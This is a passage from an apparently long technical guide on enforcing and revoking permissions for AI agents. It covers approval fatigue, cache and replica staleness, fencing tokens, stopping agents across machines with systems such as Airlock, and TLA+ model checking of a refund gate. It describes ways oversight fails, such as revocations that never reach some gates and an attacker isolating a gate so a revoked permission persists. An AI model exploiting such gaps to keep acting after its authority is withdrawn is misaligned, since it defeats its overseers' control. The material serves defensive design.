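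Finally, every path to the effect must pass through the protected service. *Matoi* (Wang, 2026) tested this condition with real worker processes and databases. The controller refused to deploy the system when the list of paths correctly included an unguarded writer. But it accepted a list wrongly marked as complete, and an unlisted writer then made 45 unauthorised changes in 45 runs. The checks on the known paths worked correctly throughout.

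### When an outside service commits the effect

A reservation works only if the service that makes the change can check it. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) requires either the permit and the effect to share one transaction or the recipient to redeem the permit before acting. If a payment company accepts neither arrangement, the shop has a weaker guarantee.

Matoi, Wang's system for authorising agent actions, shows how much a shop can still enforce. It records approvals, revocations and intended requests in a local database, in one definite order. Just before a request leaves, Matoi checks that the permission is still in force and claims the step, much as `claim` does for a refund. Wang's connector spaces out requests to respect the provider's limits, and Wang put the check after this wait because an earlier check could be out of date by the time the request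 left.

In tests on a local server, a revocation during the wait stopped every request in all 12 runs. A revocation after the claim came too late to stop the first request in all 12 runs, though Matoi blocked the second. Wang also ran the system against GitHub, where an agent posted pairs of comments. When the revocation came between the two comments, the first stayed up and Matoi withheld the second.

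A local revocation therefore can't recall a request that has already been sent, and Wang gives no limit on how long the outside service may then take to act. If the manager withdraws the lamp approval and later approves again, the second approval must count as new. Matoi increases a number every time authority changes, including when it is restored, so a request prepared under the old approval stays invalid.

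Sometimes the outcome of an action remains unknown. When Wang suppressed GitHub's confirmation, Matoi didn't resend the comment or start the next one. It looked the comment up and recorded it as posted. If it finds no match, the step stays unknown and continues to count against the budget, even if the request never left. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) takes the same approach. It adds that no local design can prevent a service from acknowledging a revocation and acting anyway, so the shop can only detect this and complain.

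### Approvals that people stop reading

All these rules cause refusals, and some refusals result in another request to a person. Strict premises make this worse. When sixteen workers held approvals for the same version of one record, the first write raised the version and invalidated the other fifteen approvals. In the LangChain tests, changing a field that the agent had never read caused at least three refusals per model, because the policy tied each approval to the whole record.

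Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* for deciding each action separately instead of granting broad trust in advance. If a person has to make every decision, the decisions soon get worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in an experiment that showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each, only 13.6% blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

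The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was comparing them with a classifier it wanted to make the default. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period.

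Tired users also stop the prompts altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command line had written a standing rule to allow certain shell commands, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. A shop could lose protection by demanding more approvals, because a manager who clicks "always allow" removes the check from every later refund.

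Experienced users may partly be replacing approval with supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which they both auto-approved actions and interrupted the agent more often. Supervision can work for edits to a draft, but an interruption comes too late to stop a payment.

One remedy is to approve changes in batches before they take effect. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of them, users had let actions run without a prompt. They built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them together. The user approves the actual changes rather than a command whose effects are hard to predict. The system still asks before the agent reads a secret, since nobody can undo that. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer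 interruptions. The method doesn't extend to effects outside the file system, though a shop could similarly hold refunds for one review at the end of the day.

A classifier can also take over the routine decisions. In Anthropic's experiment, its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

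A standing grant can be safe if it has a precise scope. Santos-Grueiro accepts one as long as the approval service uses the recorded scope to determine whether the grant covers every detail of each new effect. A manager might allow refunds of up to $100 to the original card, on orders less than 30 days old, until the end of the month. The gate can then check each refund against that rule and the current order without asking anyone. If a fact changes but the refund remains within the rule, the gate only needs to check again. The manager decides only the larger refunds, and if one of those approvals lapses, the new request should show what has changed since the previous request.

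## Bounding the delay from policy caches and remote copies

Suppose the manager gives the support agent a standing permission to issue refunds of up to $100, then withdraws it at noon. The permission service records the change immediately. But the gate that checks refunds may run on another machine and use its own copy of the permission, which can still allow refunds after noon.

Copies go out of date in several ways. The gate may cache each answer for a fixed time, such as 60 seconds, to avoid querying the service on every call. It may read from a replica, a copy of the service's database that receives changes with a delay. Or the service may send out changes as messages, which can arrive late, in the wrong order or not at all.

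Messages that arrive out of order can undo a revocation. Suppose the gate requests the permission and the service returns "allow". While that response is in transit, the manager withdraws the permission, and the message telling the gate to delete its copy arrives first. The gate has nothing to delete. Then the old response arrives, and the gate stores it for a full 60 seconds. To prevent this, the service can number its changes, and the gate can store the highest number it has received and ignore any message with a lower one.

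*Faramesh* (2026), which describes a control layer for agents, treats a cached decision as valid only while the policy version and the relevant state are unchanged. The rule is right, but a gate on another machine has to contact the service to confirm that nothing has changed, which is the request the cache is meant to avoid.

### What a revocation can rely on

In a linearizable system, as Herlihy and Wing defined it in 1990, every operation appears to take effect at a single instant between its start and its end. A check that starts after the revocation finishes must therefore deny, which includes every check that starts after the manager receives confirmation. If the revocation and a check overlap, either verdict is correct, because the system may execute concurrent requests in any order, as MIT CSAIL's *zookeeper faq* explains. Linearizability doesn't cover an allow that the gate obtained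 before the revocation and hasn't used yet.

Eventual consistency is much weaker. It guarantees only that all copies will agree at some point if changes stop. It sets no time limit, so a manager can't rely on a revocation having reached every gate by any given time.

Some systems limit how old their answers can be. ZooKeeper, a service that helps programs on different machines coordinate, lets its replicas answer reads without consulting the main server, so they can miss recent changes. ZooKeeper's *Consistency Guarantees* says that a client will either see a change within a time limit on the order of tens of seconds or detect an outage. A gate that detects an outage can switch to a stricter rule.

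### Zanzibar and the "new enemy" problem

Zanzibar is Google's permission system for services such as Drive, Photos and YouTube. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres et al., 2019) describes two forms of the "new enemy" problem, in which old permission data can expose new content to someone who has lost access.

Suppose Alice removes Bob from a folder and then asks Charlie to move new documents into it, where they inherit the folder's permissions. If a check applies Charlie's change but not Alice's earlier one, Bob can read the new documents. Or suppose Alice removes Bob from a single document and Charlie then adds text to it. If a check uses permission data from before Bob's removal, Bob can read the new text.

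Alice might have asked Charlie by phone, and no software would have a record of the call. Lamport's clocks can't order the two changes in that case, because they require every participant to pass timestamps along. Zanzibar instead stores permissions in Spanner, a Google database that gives each change a timestamp consistent with the real order of events. This handles the folder. For the document, Zanzibar uses a token called a zookie:

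1. When Charlie saves the new text, the document service asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit. Zanzibar checks this against the latest data.
2. Zanzibar returns a zookie containing a timestamp later than every permission change so far, including Bob's removal.
3. The document service stores the zookie and the new text in one atomic write.
4. When Bob tries to open the document, the service sends the zookie with its check. Zanzibar must use data at least as recent as the zookie, so it finds that Bob no longer has access.

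Zanzibar can still answer most checks from a nearby copy, because most content is older than the delay between copies. In December 2018, checks with zookies more than ten seconds old outnumbered checks with newer zookies by about 100 to 1. Both took about 3 milliseconds at the median. At the 99th percentile, checks with older zookies took 15 milliseconds and those with newer zookies took 76, because fresh data often required a trip to another region. Changing a permission took 127 milliseconds at the median.

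Even with a zookie, a revocation can take effect late. If Alice removes Bob and nobody edits the document afterward, a check may briefly use older data and let Bob read text that was already available to him. That may be acceptable for a document, but every refund by an agent is a new effect, so the refund gate should use the kind of check that Zanzibar requires for edits, which always uses the latest data. Even then, a revocation can arrive between the check and the payment unless the gate also uses a reservation or a similar guard.

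Current systems offer the same choice. SpiceDB, a permission database based on Zanzibar, returns a ZedToken that an application stores beside its content. AuthZed's *api consistency* explains that the application should replace the token whenever the content or access to it changes, if necessary by making a fully consistent check. AuthZed's *consistency is the key to performance and safety* recommends the faster `minimize_latency` setting for listing documents, since the main risk is that someone sees a title they shouldn't. A developer who uses that setting in a payment tool takes a much larger risk. OpenFGA also implements Zanzibar's design, according to OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?*.

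### Leases and the paused worker

A lease is a right that expires after a set time unless the holder renews it. emptysqua.re's *Leases*, a review of the original paper on the technique, describes a cache whose server promises not to change a record during the lease unless the leaseholder agrees. A revocation must therefore wait until every gate has agreed or its lease has expired. The manager waits longer for confirmation than with an ordinary cache, but can rely on that confirmation if the clocks are accurate enough.

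A lease can also give one worker at a time the right to act, and it expires so that a crashed worker doesn't hold that right forever. Kleppmann (2016) shows how this can fail when a worker pauses. In this version of his example, two workers handle order 1042 under ten-second leases, and the lock service gives each new lease a higher number than the last, called a fencing token.

| Time | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Order database |
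|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | gets the lease and token 33 | | |
| 1 s | pauses | | |
| 10 s | its lease expires while it is paused | | |
| 11 s | | gets the lease and token 34 | |
| 12 s | | writes with token 34 | accepts the write and stores 34 |
| 15 s | wakes and writes with token 33 | | refuses, because 33 is lower than 34 |

Without the tokens, the database would accept both writes. Kleppmann notes that HBase, a widely used database, once had this bug. Long pauses can happen when a language runtime stops a program to reclaim memory, or when too many programs compete for a processor.

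Checking the lease just before the write doesn't help, because the worker can pause between the check and the write. The write can also be delayed after it leaves a perfectly healthy worker. In one incident at GitHub, the network held packets for about 90 seconds. Neither the worker nor the lock service can tell when such a write will arrive, so the database itself has to compare the tokens. It can do this in the same statement as the write:

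```
UPDATE order_items SET refund_state = 'reserved', token = 33
WHERE order_id = 1042 AND item = 'lamp'
  AND refund_state = 'none' AND token <= 33;
```

After worker 2's write, the stored token is 34, so this statement changes no rows. The tokens must always increase. Kleppmann objected to Redlock, a lock algorithm for the Redis data store, mainly because it produced random values instead. Redlock's author published a rebuttal, but Kleppmann stood by the objection. Hazelcast, another data store, offers a lock that issues increasing tokens, but the builder must still make the protected service check them.

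For fencing to enforce a revocation, the revocation must raise the minimum token that the database accepts, for example in a shared row that every refund transaction locks first. Otherwise, the database refuses token 33 only after it has received a higher one. If the manager withdraws the agent's permission and no other worker takes over, no higher token arrives, and the paused worker's refund still goes through.

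*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) extends this idea to work spread across several services. An agent may have queued jobs or passed credentials to a helper before the revocation, so cancelling the agent, revoking its token or ending its process may not stop the effects. In this design, a revocation retires a numbered period of authority, and every service that can commit an effect installs a fence against that number. In a small test, a previously scheduled effect still went through after cancellation alone and after revocation without fences, but not in either of the two runs that combined revocation with fences. If a service doesn't confirm its fence, the system reports the outcome as indeterminate, even after a timeout.

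The fence works only if each queued job carries the version number of the permission that authorised it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) also recommends recording this version. If a payment company can't compare version numbers, it can't enforce the fence, and the shop can rely only on its own gate.

### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

A worker with an old plan caused a large outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), with no AI agent involved. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the system that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database many other AWS services depend on. One program regularly produced plans listing which addresses to use. Three independent workers, called Enactors, applied the plans to DynamoDB's endpoints, the names through which customers reach it. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer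 than the last one applied.

| First Enactor | Second Enactor |
|---|---|
| checks that its plan is newer, and starts | |
| gets stuck retrying several endpoints | applies a much newer plan to every endpoint |
| applies its old plan to the main regional endpoint | starts deleting plans that are many generations old |
| | deletes the old plan, which the main endpoint is now using |

The deletion removed every address for the main endpoint at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. It also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so operators had to repair the system by hand. AWS restored the address records at 2:25 a.m., but problems in other services lasted until the following afternoon.

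This is the same failure as the stale refund, but with a plan instead of a payment. Each update was already a transaction, so an endpoint always got a complete plan, but not necessarily the newest one. The same transaction also needed to check that the plan's number was higher than the number already at that endpoint.

The clean-up also selected plans for deletion by age alone, without checking whether an endpoint was using them. If it had checked this atomically with the deletion, the main endpoint would have kept an old list of addresses, which is much better than an empty one. AWS turned off the automation worldwide and said it would fix the race before turning it on again.

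### A revocation budget

A builder can calculate how much an agent could still do after its permission is revoked. Suppose the agent makes 5 calls a second, the refund gate caches permissions for 60 seconds, clock error can add 2 seconds, and a task takes up to 30 seconds from admission to its effect.

In the worst case, the gate copies the permission just before the manager withdraws it. With r for the call rate, T for the cache time, ε for the clock error and D for the longest task:

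- calls admitted after the revocation: `r × (T + ε) = 5 × 62 = 310`
- time until the last effect: `T + ε + D = 60 + 2 + 30 = 92 seconds`

The first figure excludes calls that the gate had already admitted when the manager acted. Up to 5 × 30 = 150 of those calls may still be running, so as many as 460 effects can occur after the revocation.

Each remedy reduces a different part of the budget:

| Change to the design | Calls admitted after revocation | Last effect |
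|---|---|---|
| none | 310 | 92 s |
| measure the cache time on the gate's own timer | 300 | 90 s |
| shorten the cache time to 5 seconds | 35 | 37 s |
| limit tasks to 5 seconds | 310 | 67 s |
| notify the gate within 1 second | 5 | 31 s |
| let each cached permission cover only 20 calls | 20 | 34 s at this rate, 92 s if the agent slows down |
| ask the permission service again just before the effect | 310 | however long the request takes after that check |
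| raise the minimum token at the resource within 1 second | 310 | 1 s |

The gate's own timer removes the clock error only if the gate starts the timer when it sends the question. If it starts the timer when the answer arrives, the transit time is added to the cache's lifetime. A second cache can add much more. If a helper agent's machine copies the gate's answer and starts a new 60-second timer, the permission can last about two minutes. Sending the original expiry time with the answer prevents this.

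The limit on calls is useful because it holds however fast the agent works. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) simulated an agent making 100 calls per unit of time with a permission cached for 60 units. The agent made 6,000 unauthorised calls after the permission was revoked. Notifying the agent, with a delay of 5 units, reduced this to 500, and a limit of 50 calls per permission reduced it to 50. These figures follow directly from the simulation's settings, so they don't show how real agents behave. The limit also applies to each permission separately, so ten helpers with their own permissions could make 500 calls between them. For refunds, a limit in dollars would be more useful than one in calls.

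The last two remedies let the agent start up to 310 calls but block their effects. This wastes some work but keeps those calls from paying out money, so a shop might use a 60-second cache for lookups and a fresh check or a fence for refunds.

### When a revocation has reached every gate

Notifying the gates helps only if the notice reaches all of them. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with eight gates and two receivers, each passing revocations to four of the gates. They blocked the path from one receiver to its gates. That receiver still acknowledged each revocation and saved it to disk, so the revocation looked successful to the sender. But its four gates still had the old permission and let through all 112 of the 225 calls that went to them. This happened in all 30 rounds, and again in all 30 when Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment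 on new machines.

The share of about half reflects how the calls were divided, so it isn't an estimate of how often revocations fail. The experiment does show that an acknowledgement from a message service isn't enough to confirm a revocation. Liu and colleagues accept a revocation as complete only if every registered gate has confirmed that it is enforcing the denial, and separate records show no forbidden effect during a fixed period afterwards. These checks cover only registered gates, so an unregistered gate could still let refunds through.

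In a related test, an agent chose its own calls after the revocation. When the gates had enforced the deny, they refused all 31 of its later calls. When some gates hadn't received the deny, those gates let through 344 calls, which caused 145 effects. The manager's screen should therefore show "withdrawing" until all the gates have confirmed the deny, and list any that haven't.

### When the policy service is unreachable

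If the gate can't reach the permission service, it has to deny calls or keep using old permissions. Pang and colleagues made high availability a goal for Zanzibar because Google's services would have to deny users access whenever Zanzibar didn't respond.

If the gate keeps using expired permissions when it can't reach the permission service, the revocation budget has no limit. DynamoDB's addresses were missing for 157 minutes. If a permission service had been down that long and the gate had kept extending its cached permission, the agent could have made 47,100 calls after a revocation instead of 310. An attacker who can cut the gate off from the service could deliberately keep a revoked permission in effect.

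A fixed choice for the whole system is therefore too crude. For the shop, the rules might look like this:

| Action | What the gate does during an outage |
|---|---|
| look up an order for its owner | accept a cached permission up to ten minutes old |
| draft a reply for a clerk to review | accept a cached permission up to an hour old |
| send an e-mail | hold it and check again when the service returns |
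| issue a refund | deny it and pass the case to a clerk |
| stop the agent | accept the command without asking the permission service |

The last row is easy to overlook. If a stop command needs approval from the service that is down, failing closed would block the stop and leave the agent running. The gate can instead verify the manager's signature on the command with a key it already holds.

The gate also has to recognise an outage, which can produce invalid answers as well as error messages. AWS designed its Support Center to bypass an account service if that service failed to respond successfully. During the October outage, the account service returned invalid responses, so the bypass didn't work and the Support Center blocked legitimate customers. A gate should handle a valid deny, an invalid answer and no answer as separate cases. It must always enforce a valid deny, but it can apply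 the action's outage rule if the answer is invalid or missing.

### Stopping many agents across machines

By the time someone revokes one agent's permission, other agents may already have acted on its output. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Airlock, that stops the affected agents without stopping the rest. It records which agents have read which data. When an alert identifies bad data, Airlock traces which agents have used it and sends stop commands to their machines.

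A program on each machine handles every registered effect. Just before each effect, it checks again whether a stop applies, while holding the same lock that incoming stop commands take. The central controller treats the stop as complete only when every affected machine has confirmed it and the controller has read their logs up to that point, because a log may show that the bad data has spread further.

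In the main tests, a stop command took 0.18 seconds to arrive at the median and 0.55 seconds at the 90th percentile. At the 99th percentile, it took 2.3 seconds to reach the busiest part of the system. At 5 calls a second, a system makes about one call during the median delay and 11 during the 2.3-second delay.

Zhan and colleagues ran the same workflows with the built-in controls of LangGraph and A2A, Google's protocol for agents that delegate tasks to each other. Here are the results for runs in which one agent produced bad data:

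| Control | Runs with no bad effect after the alert | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, pause everything affected | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, block the fewest actions needed | 42 of 42 | 100% |

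Cancelling the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. Deleting their queued actions wouldn't have helped much, because agents had issued only one of the 76 bad effects that were still preventable when the alert came. Returning to a checkpoint avoided new bad effects but repeated 25 outside actions, which for a shop could mean paying refunds twice.

The stop can start only after the alert. In one smart-home test, the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work, and by then seven bad lamp commands had typically gone out. In the main comparisons, the testers also supplied the alert and its correct source, whereas a real operator has to find the source.

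Airlock was also much slower at scale. With 63 agents on 63 simulated sites, the central controller fell 52 to 91 seconds behind in reading the logs. It never wrongly reported that it had contained the fault, but bad effects got through in 21 of 22 runs. An order to stop every agent doesn't require tracing the data, so operators should keep one available for when the selective stop is too slow.

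## Model checking the design

Most of the faults described so far occur only when steps happen in one particular order, such as a revocation arriving between a check and a payment. Reviewers tend to think through only the sequences they expect. In model checking, a builder writes a small description of the design, and a program explores every state the description can reach, looking for one that breaks a stated rule. The builder can do this before writing any of the gate's code.

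The sequences of steps that lead to a failure can be long. *PaxosLease Revisited* (Trencséni, 2026) checks a 2012 lease-granting protocol, which two open-source systems had implemented, and changes three of its rules as a result, two of them for safety. In one variant, where a machine that restarts counts as the same lease owner as before, two machines can hold the lease at once. The run that the checker found is 43 states long and involves two restarts and two late messages.

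### States, steps and invariants

TLA+ is a language for such descriptions, designed by Lamport, and TLC is its usual checker. A TLA+ description has four main parts:

- Variables hold everything that can change. A state gives a value to each of them.
- `Init` states the values at the start.
- `Next` lists the possible steps. Each step has a condition on the current values and sets the new ones. A prime marks a new value, so `verdict' = "allow"` means that the verdict is "allow" after the step.
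- An invariant is a statement that must be true in every reachable state.

When several steps are possible in a state, TLC tries each one, so it covers every interleaving without reference to time. If it reaches a state that breaks the invariant, it prints a counterexample listing the states from the start to the violation. TLC explores states close to the start first, so the counterexample is normally as short as possible. TLC stops after the first violation, which could hide others. *AgentRFC* (2026), which covers the security of agent protocols, therefore describes a separate TLC run for each of its 11 invariants.

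### A refund gate in three designs

The model below describes one refund. A checker allows or denies it, a revoker can withdraw permission, and a worker pays the refund. In TLA+, `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and `\*` starts a comment.

```
---- MODULE RefundGate ----
VARIABLES verdict,     \* the verdict now in force
          seen,        \* the verdict the worker last read
          paidUnder    \* the verdict in force at the payment

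Init == verdict = "none" /\ seen = "none" /\ paidUnder = "unpaid"

\* checker
Allow  == verdict = "none"  /\ verdict' = "allow"
          /\ UNCHANGED <<seen, paidUnder>>
Deny   == verdict = "none"  /\ verdict' = "deny"
          /\ UNCHANGED <<seen, paidUnder>>
\* revoker
Revoke == verdict = "allow" /\ verdict' = "deny"
          /\ UNCHANGED <<seen, paidUnder>>
\* worker
Read   == paidUnder = "unpaid" /\ seen' = verdict
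          /\ UNCHANGED <<verdict, paidUnder>>
Pay    == paidUnder = "unpaid" /\ paidUnder' = verdict
          /\ UNCHANGED <<verdict, seen>>

Others == Allow \/ Deny \/ Revoke

NextAnytime   == Others \/ Pay
NextReadFirst == Others \/ Read \/ (seen = "allow" /\ Pay)
NextAtomic    == Others \/ (verdict = "allow" /\ Pay)

PaidOnlyIfAllowed == paidUnder \in {"unpaid", "allow"}
====
```

The three `Next` lines are three designs. In the anytime design, the worker may pay whenever it likes. In the read-first design, it may pay once it has read an allow in an earlier step. In the atomic design, testing the verdict and paying are a single step. A short configuration file tells TLC which design to check:

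```
INIT Init
NEXT NextReadFirst
INVARIANT PaidOnlyIfAllowed
CHECK_DEADLOCK FALSE
```

The last line is there because TLC normally reports a deadlock when it reaches a state with no possible next step. In this model, such a state just means that the run has finished, for example because the checker denied a refund.

The model is small enough to work through by hand. In the anytime design, a single step breaks the invariant:

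| Step | verdict | paidUnder |
|---|---|---|
| start | none | unpaid |
| Pay | none | none |

This is the early refund. In the read-first design, the shortest counterexample takes four steps:

| Step | verdict | seen | paidUnder |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | none | unpaid |
| Allow | allow | none | unpaid |
| Read | allow | allow | unpaid |
| Revoke | deny | allow | unpaid |
| Pay | deny | allow | deny |

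No shorter sequence of steps leads to a bad payment. The worker can't pay until it has read an allow, so `Allow` and `Read` have to come first, and the payment is bad only if a revocation follows the read. Having the worker read the verdict again just before paying doesn't prevent this. In the model, the worker can already read the verdict any number of times, and a revocation can follow the last read.

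In the atomic design, `seen` never changes, and there are only five reachable states:

| State | verdict | paidUnder | Possible next steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | unpaid | Allow leads to 2, Deny to 3 |
| 2 | allow | unpaid | Revoke leads to 3, Pay to 4 |
| 3 | deny | unpaid | none |
| 4 | allow | allow | Revoke leads to 5 |
| 5 | deny | allow | none |

Every step from a state in the table leads to another state in the table, and `paidUnder` is "unpaid" or "allow" in all of these states. The atomic design therefore satisfies the invariant. The `claim` function and the conditional database writes described earlier are ways to implement this design.

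The model needs the variable `paidUnder` because of state 5, in which the manager has withdrawn an approval after a proper refund. TLC evaluates an invariant in one state at a time, without the history that led there. If the model recorded only whether the refund had gone out, and the invariant required a paid refund to have an allow verdict, state 5 would violate the invariant even though the refund was proper. The rule concerns the verdict in force at the commit, so the model has to save that verdict when the commit happens.

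*Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) proves a general version of the read-first design's failure. If a system decides in one step and acts in a later one, and outside events can change the facts in between, then in some run the system does something that the facts at the time of the action forbid. A more sophisticated policy doesn't help, because it can use only the facts available when it decides.

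The proof assumes that the system can't delay those outside events. A lock breaks this assumption if it makes the revoker wait from the read until the payment, so a read-first design with such a lock behaves like the atomic one. Fernandez also covers requests that the system passes to a person. After the person approves, the system has to recheck the facts and act in a single step, or the gap between check and action opens again.

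### Four anomalies between agents

The refund model has one worker and one fact. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, models several agents that share data and a list of tools. Each operation has three phases:

1. Read: the agent records the values it reads and the tools available.
2. Generate: the language model works out what to do, for seconds or minutes, while other agents may change anything.
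3. Write: the agent's changes to the shared data all take effect at once.

Khan defines four anomalies in TLA+. The last column applies them to the shop.

| Anomaly | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| stale generation | another agent changes a value after this agent has read it and before it writes | the stale refund |
| phantom tool | the tool that the agent chose is gone by the time it writes | the shop switches off automatic refunds while the model is composing one |
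| causal cascade | the system undoes one operation, but another that relied on it stands | a refund reservation is rolled back after a second agent has closed the case because of it |
| tool-effect reordering | effects happen in a different order from the one the agent intended | the "refund sent" e-mail arrives before the refund |

TLC found an example of each with no more than two agents. The stale generation example has five states and resembles the counterexample for the read-first design.

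Khan arranges the anomalies into five levels of protection. L0 permits all four. L1 rules out stale generation, L2 also rules out causal cascades, L3 adds tool-effect reordering, and L4 adds phantom tools. Khan acknowledges that this order is a practical choice among 24 equally valid ones. A team that often switches tools off might want protection against phantom tools at a much lower level.

L1 requires more than having each agent read a consistent snapshot of the data. TLC found a run in which an agent's read was correct when it happened but out of date by the time the agent wrote. As with the stale refund, a better read can't prevent this.

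Khan then proved many properties of working code with Verus, which checks proofs about Rust programs. The development has 274 proof obligations, or separate statements that Verus must confirm. They show that the programs for detecting anomalies match the anomalies' formal definitions, though the one for causal cascades uses a broader definition that can raise false alarms. They also show that two runtimes, one with locks and one with serializable snapshot isolation, prevent stale generation.

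There is less evidence for the higher levels. Khan proved properties of separate models and small programs for L2 to L4, but tested only the L2 program in sessions with real language models. A supervisor withdrew a plan in 120 of those sessions, and the program prevented the causal cascade in all 120. The proofs also assume, among other things, that Rust's standard lock works as documented.

How often these anomalies occur depends mostly on whether agents share data that changes. Khan's detector found no stale generation in 600 traces from a public collection, few of which involved one agent reading shared data that another then changed. In a test where three agents shared a workspace, it found stale generation in 90 of 100 sessions.

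### What prevention costs

Khan measured the overhead of prevention in 900 sessions with GPT-4o and 900 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Snapshot isolation, which lets agents work freely and rejects stale writes at the end, added little overhead compared with no protection. In a more sensitive comparison, it used about 8% more tokens on one of three workloads.

Locking also added almost no cost on two workloads. On the third, where three agents handled a support ticket in turn, it raised the cost by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude. With Claude, the median session also lengthened from 10.5 to 21.4 seconds. When Khan forced many conflicts in a separate test, each rejected write required about one extra generation, so the agents use about 11% more tokens if one write in ten fails.

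These figures slightly understate the overhead of prevention because they leave out lost work. On a workload where an editor and a reviewer shared a document, both methods discarded the reviewer's change in every session. The sessions used about as many tokens as before but no longer produced a review.

Snapshot isolation also missed stale generation in 3% of the support-ticket sessions. In its usual form, it doesn't validate an operation that writes nothing, so an agent can read an old ticket, write nothing, and pass a conclusion based on the stale fact to the next agent in a message.

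Khan's framework treats generation as deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same output. A real model's output can vary for the same inputs, unless the system records each output and reuses it on replay, as Temporal does. The proofs about recorded runs don't need this assumption, because they allow an agent to write any value. The assumption matters when someone concludes from a changed value that the agent would have acted differently.

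Khan gave agents the fresh value and measured how often their decisions changed. When the task was to set a ticket's priority, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. Reviewers changed their conclusion in all 43 cases, engineers in 18 of 33 and editors in none of 100. A guard that rejects every stale write would have made the editors redo all of their work unnecessarily, but the extra work is worthwhile when the write is a payment.

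### State explosion

*Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) describes a protocol that keeps agents' copies of a shared document up to date, much as processors keep their caches consistent. Each copy is modified, exclusive, shared or invalid. Parakhin reports that TLC explored about 2,400 states for three agents and found no violation.

Each agent can be in one of four conditions, so three agents have 4³ = 64 possible combinations and ten have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576, before counting version numbers and other variables. People check small models because of this rapid growth, known as state explosion. Parakhin believes the protocol's rules also hold for ten agents but says nobody has checked.

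A counterexample from a small model is good evidence about larger systems. If two agents can cause a fault, ten can too, because the other eight can stay idle. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) relies on this and uses TLC to find attacks in deliberately small configurations.

A clean result from a small model is weaker evidence. Suppose nothing enforces the shop's $100 daily cap, and each agent refunds $40 to the same customer. Two agents refund $80 between them, so checking a model with two agents reveals no violation, but a third agent would bring the total to $120 and exceed the cap.

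It also helps to check that a model can fail. Parakhin reports that when the protocol stops invalidating other copies before a write, TLC finds two agents with modified copies. This can't happen in the printed specification, because the write step invalidates every other copy. The printed version also breaks its own rule that an agent's step count can exceed its last synchronised version by at most 3. An agent that starts at version 1 and reads five times in a row exceeds it by 4. The step count also has no upper limit, so the printed model has infinitely many states, not 2,400. Parakhin presumably ran TLC on a different version.

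A builder can guard against this by keeping the exact files that TLC checked and by breaking the design on purpose. If removing a safety step produces no counterexample, either the step is redundant or the invariant is too weak to test it. In the refund model, the anytime and read-first designs are the deliberately broken versions.

### Verifying SoundGate's core

Khan applied four tools to the admission logic of SoundGate, the external gate described earlier. A run in this model can contain several effects, each with its own key.

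| Tool | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verus | a model of the gate, one operation at a time | 11 items proved |
| TLC | a model with every interleaving, up to four runs with three effects each | 74,805,201 states, no violation |
| TLAPS, a proof checker for TLA+ | the same model as TLC, with any number of runs and effects | 68 proof obligations proved |
| Loom, which explores thread interleavings in Rust code | the gate's actual code, with two threads | 3 small tests, no failure |

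The TLC figure is a good example of state explosion because one can reproduce it by hand. While a run is active, each effect is new, held, released or rejected, so three effects give 4³ = 64 states. A cancelled run has no held effects, so it adds 3³ = 27. A closed run keeps no record of its effects and adds 2, for a total of 93 states per run. The runs don't affect each other, so three runs have 93³ = 804,357 states and four have 93⁴ = 74,805,201, which match the totals Khan reports.

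The search with four runs took about 29 minutes on 16 threads. Adding a fifth run would bring the total to about 7 billion states, and the search would take about 45 hours at the same speed. Checking a single run would be much quicker but would miss some faults. For example, if a gate identified effects by key alone, a rejection in one run could block an effect in another.

TLAPS avoids the explosion because it checks proofs instead of listing states. A proof by induction shows that an invariant holds at the start and that no step can break it, which covers any number of runs. The atomic refund design has a short proof of this kind. `PaidOnlyIfAllowed` is true at the start, and it stays true because only `Pay` changes `paidUnder` and `Pay` can happen only when the verdict is "allow".

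Larger designs usually need a stronger invariant for the induction to work. SoundGate's invariant has three parts: no effect is both released and rejected, a held effect has no decision yet, and a closed run keeps no record of individual effects.

Model checking also found a fault. If someone rejected an effect after the gate had released it, the gate recorded it as both released and rejected. Verus flagged the same step. Khan changed the gate so that it refuses any decision on an effect it has already released.

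In the TLA+ model, an approval or rejection can arrive at any moment, no matter who sends it. The proof therefore also covers the program that rejects effects held too long, so Khan didn't have to model it separately. The refund model is similarly general because `Revoke` can stand for a manager, an expiry time or a stop button.

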